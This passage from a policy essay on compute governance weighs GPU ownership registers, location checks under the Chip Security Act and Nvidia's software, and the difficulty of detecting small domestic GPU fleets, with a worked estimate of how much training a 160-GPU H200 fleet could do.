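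Most of the fields in a simple register are already on an order form. If each entry took 15 minutes, a builder that sold 200 covered machines a year would spend about 50 hours on that year's entries. Tracing each buyer's owners would take much longer, but the regulator could do that once per buyer and issue a registration number, which every seller would then enter with the order.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it could increase sales. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports, because without them it must choose between broad export restrictions and widespread diversion. Huizenga's text supports this argument because it calls for the Commerce Department to recommend looser controls for products with security mechanisms. But the text doesn't guarantee looser controls, so exporters could bear the cost without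 getting more sales.

Location software and a register raise different privacy concerns. Nvidia says its program collects only data about the machine and can't change the server's settings, and the company has published the code so that customers can check. The Center for AI Safety says ping-based checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. A rough location reveals much less than the work a company does on its GPUs. A register, by contrast, could hold the home address of a freelancer who owns one powerful workstation.

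Exempting small orders would protect the freelancer, but it would also exempt all 20 orders in the example if the minimum were nine GPUs or more. A regulator could instead record small orders and delete the records after a few years unless the orders became part of a larger total, though buyers would have to trust the regulator to delete them.

Machines that sellers have already delivered are harder to register. Huizenga's requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a product abroad, so it would not cover a server that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stayed with the same owner. Nvidia could ask owners to install its software on older servers, although attestation would not be available on H100s. A register of owners would include old machines, but would rely on people to declare them. Officials could compare the declarations with manufacturers' shipment lists and follow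 up on missing serial numbers. Some of the missing servers would be broken or scrapped, and their owners might be unable to prove it.

Resale creates a similar problem. A bankrupt start-up may sell its servers at auction without anyone thinking to update the register. Governments could copy a common rule for cars and keep the old owner responsible until the transfer is on record. That would give the seller a reason to report the sale even if the buyer preferred to stay hidden. The rule would work less well for loose GPUs, since a dealer can remove eight from a server and sell them separately.

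Insiders could also enter false information. The managers accused of helping Flying Tiger in Taiwan could have registered it as an ordinary local user. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* answers this objection by proposing regular and surprise audits, in which inspectors would compare entries with factory logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase data from large users. A customs declaration for Japan would have contradicted an entry that placed Flying Tiger's servers in Taiwan.

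That comparison works well if customs officers record the goods' serial numbers at a border. If a dishonest reseller moved a server between warehouses in the same country, the only other record might be its own delivery note, which it could also forge. A signed reply from the GPU would be better evidence of its location because a salesperson can't edit it, but somebody would have to visit to check where older chips are.

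These registers would record chips that people own or transfer, so they might not include an order that a seller refused, such as the $170 million Thai order. Covering refused orders would require a separate rule that sellers report them.

### Small fleets inside one country

The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's new requirement could both work as intended and still not find hidden fleets in the United States. Huizenga's text excludes chips in the country, and Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds outside it. If all five sellers and the buyer in the example were in Texas, neither measure would require anyone to report the 160 GPUs.

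A fleet of that size can do serious work. Each H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. If the GPUs average 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform:

160 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a short piece of training text). A model with 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so the fleet could train it in about three months. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, took around 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same fleet 19 years. A treaty that restricted only the largest training runs would not need to cover this fleet, but one with a limit near 10²³ operations would.

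The calculation assumes fast links between the servers. If the servers were in several buildings, they would spend more time exchanging data and train more slowly. Fleet Intelligence's location estimate wouldn't show whether two servers 10 miles apart were working together. An inspector would need network records or access to the machines to find out.

Export cases provide little evidence about how well anyone could find such fleets. Moving a server from Malaysia to China breaks a promise about its location and may leave customs papers, while servers that stay in Texas may never cross a border or break any rule. The investigator has to find a suspicious total among many legitimate ones, including Purdue's 244 GPUs.

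Some hardware could also fall outside the register. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves consumer GPUs out of its analysis and doesn't settle whether they could be used to break an agreement. A register that adopted BIS's main limit of 4,800 TPP per chip would not cover the RTX PRO 5000. About 620 of those cards have the same total TPP as 160 H200s. They would be much less convenient for training a large model because they have less memory and slower links, but a buyer who wanted to avoid registration might accept that.

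A pilot could test whether officials can find small fleets using pooled records. Dell, its distributors and its resellers could give a regulator their sales records for one state, with customers' names removed and their addresses and payment details coded. Officials could then try to identify the fleets of universities whose purchases are already public, and count the servers they missed. These universities don't hide their purchases behind 20 companies, so officials could expect to do no better against a buyer who did.
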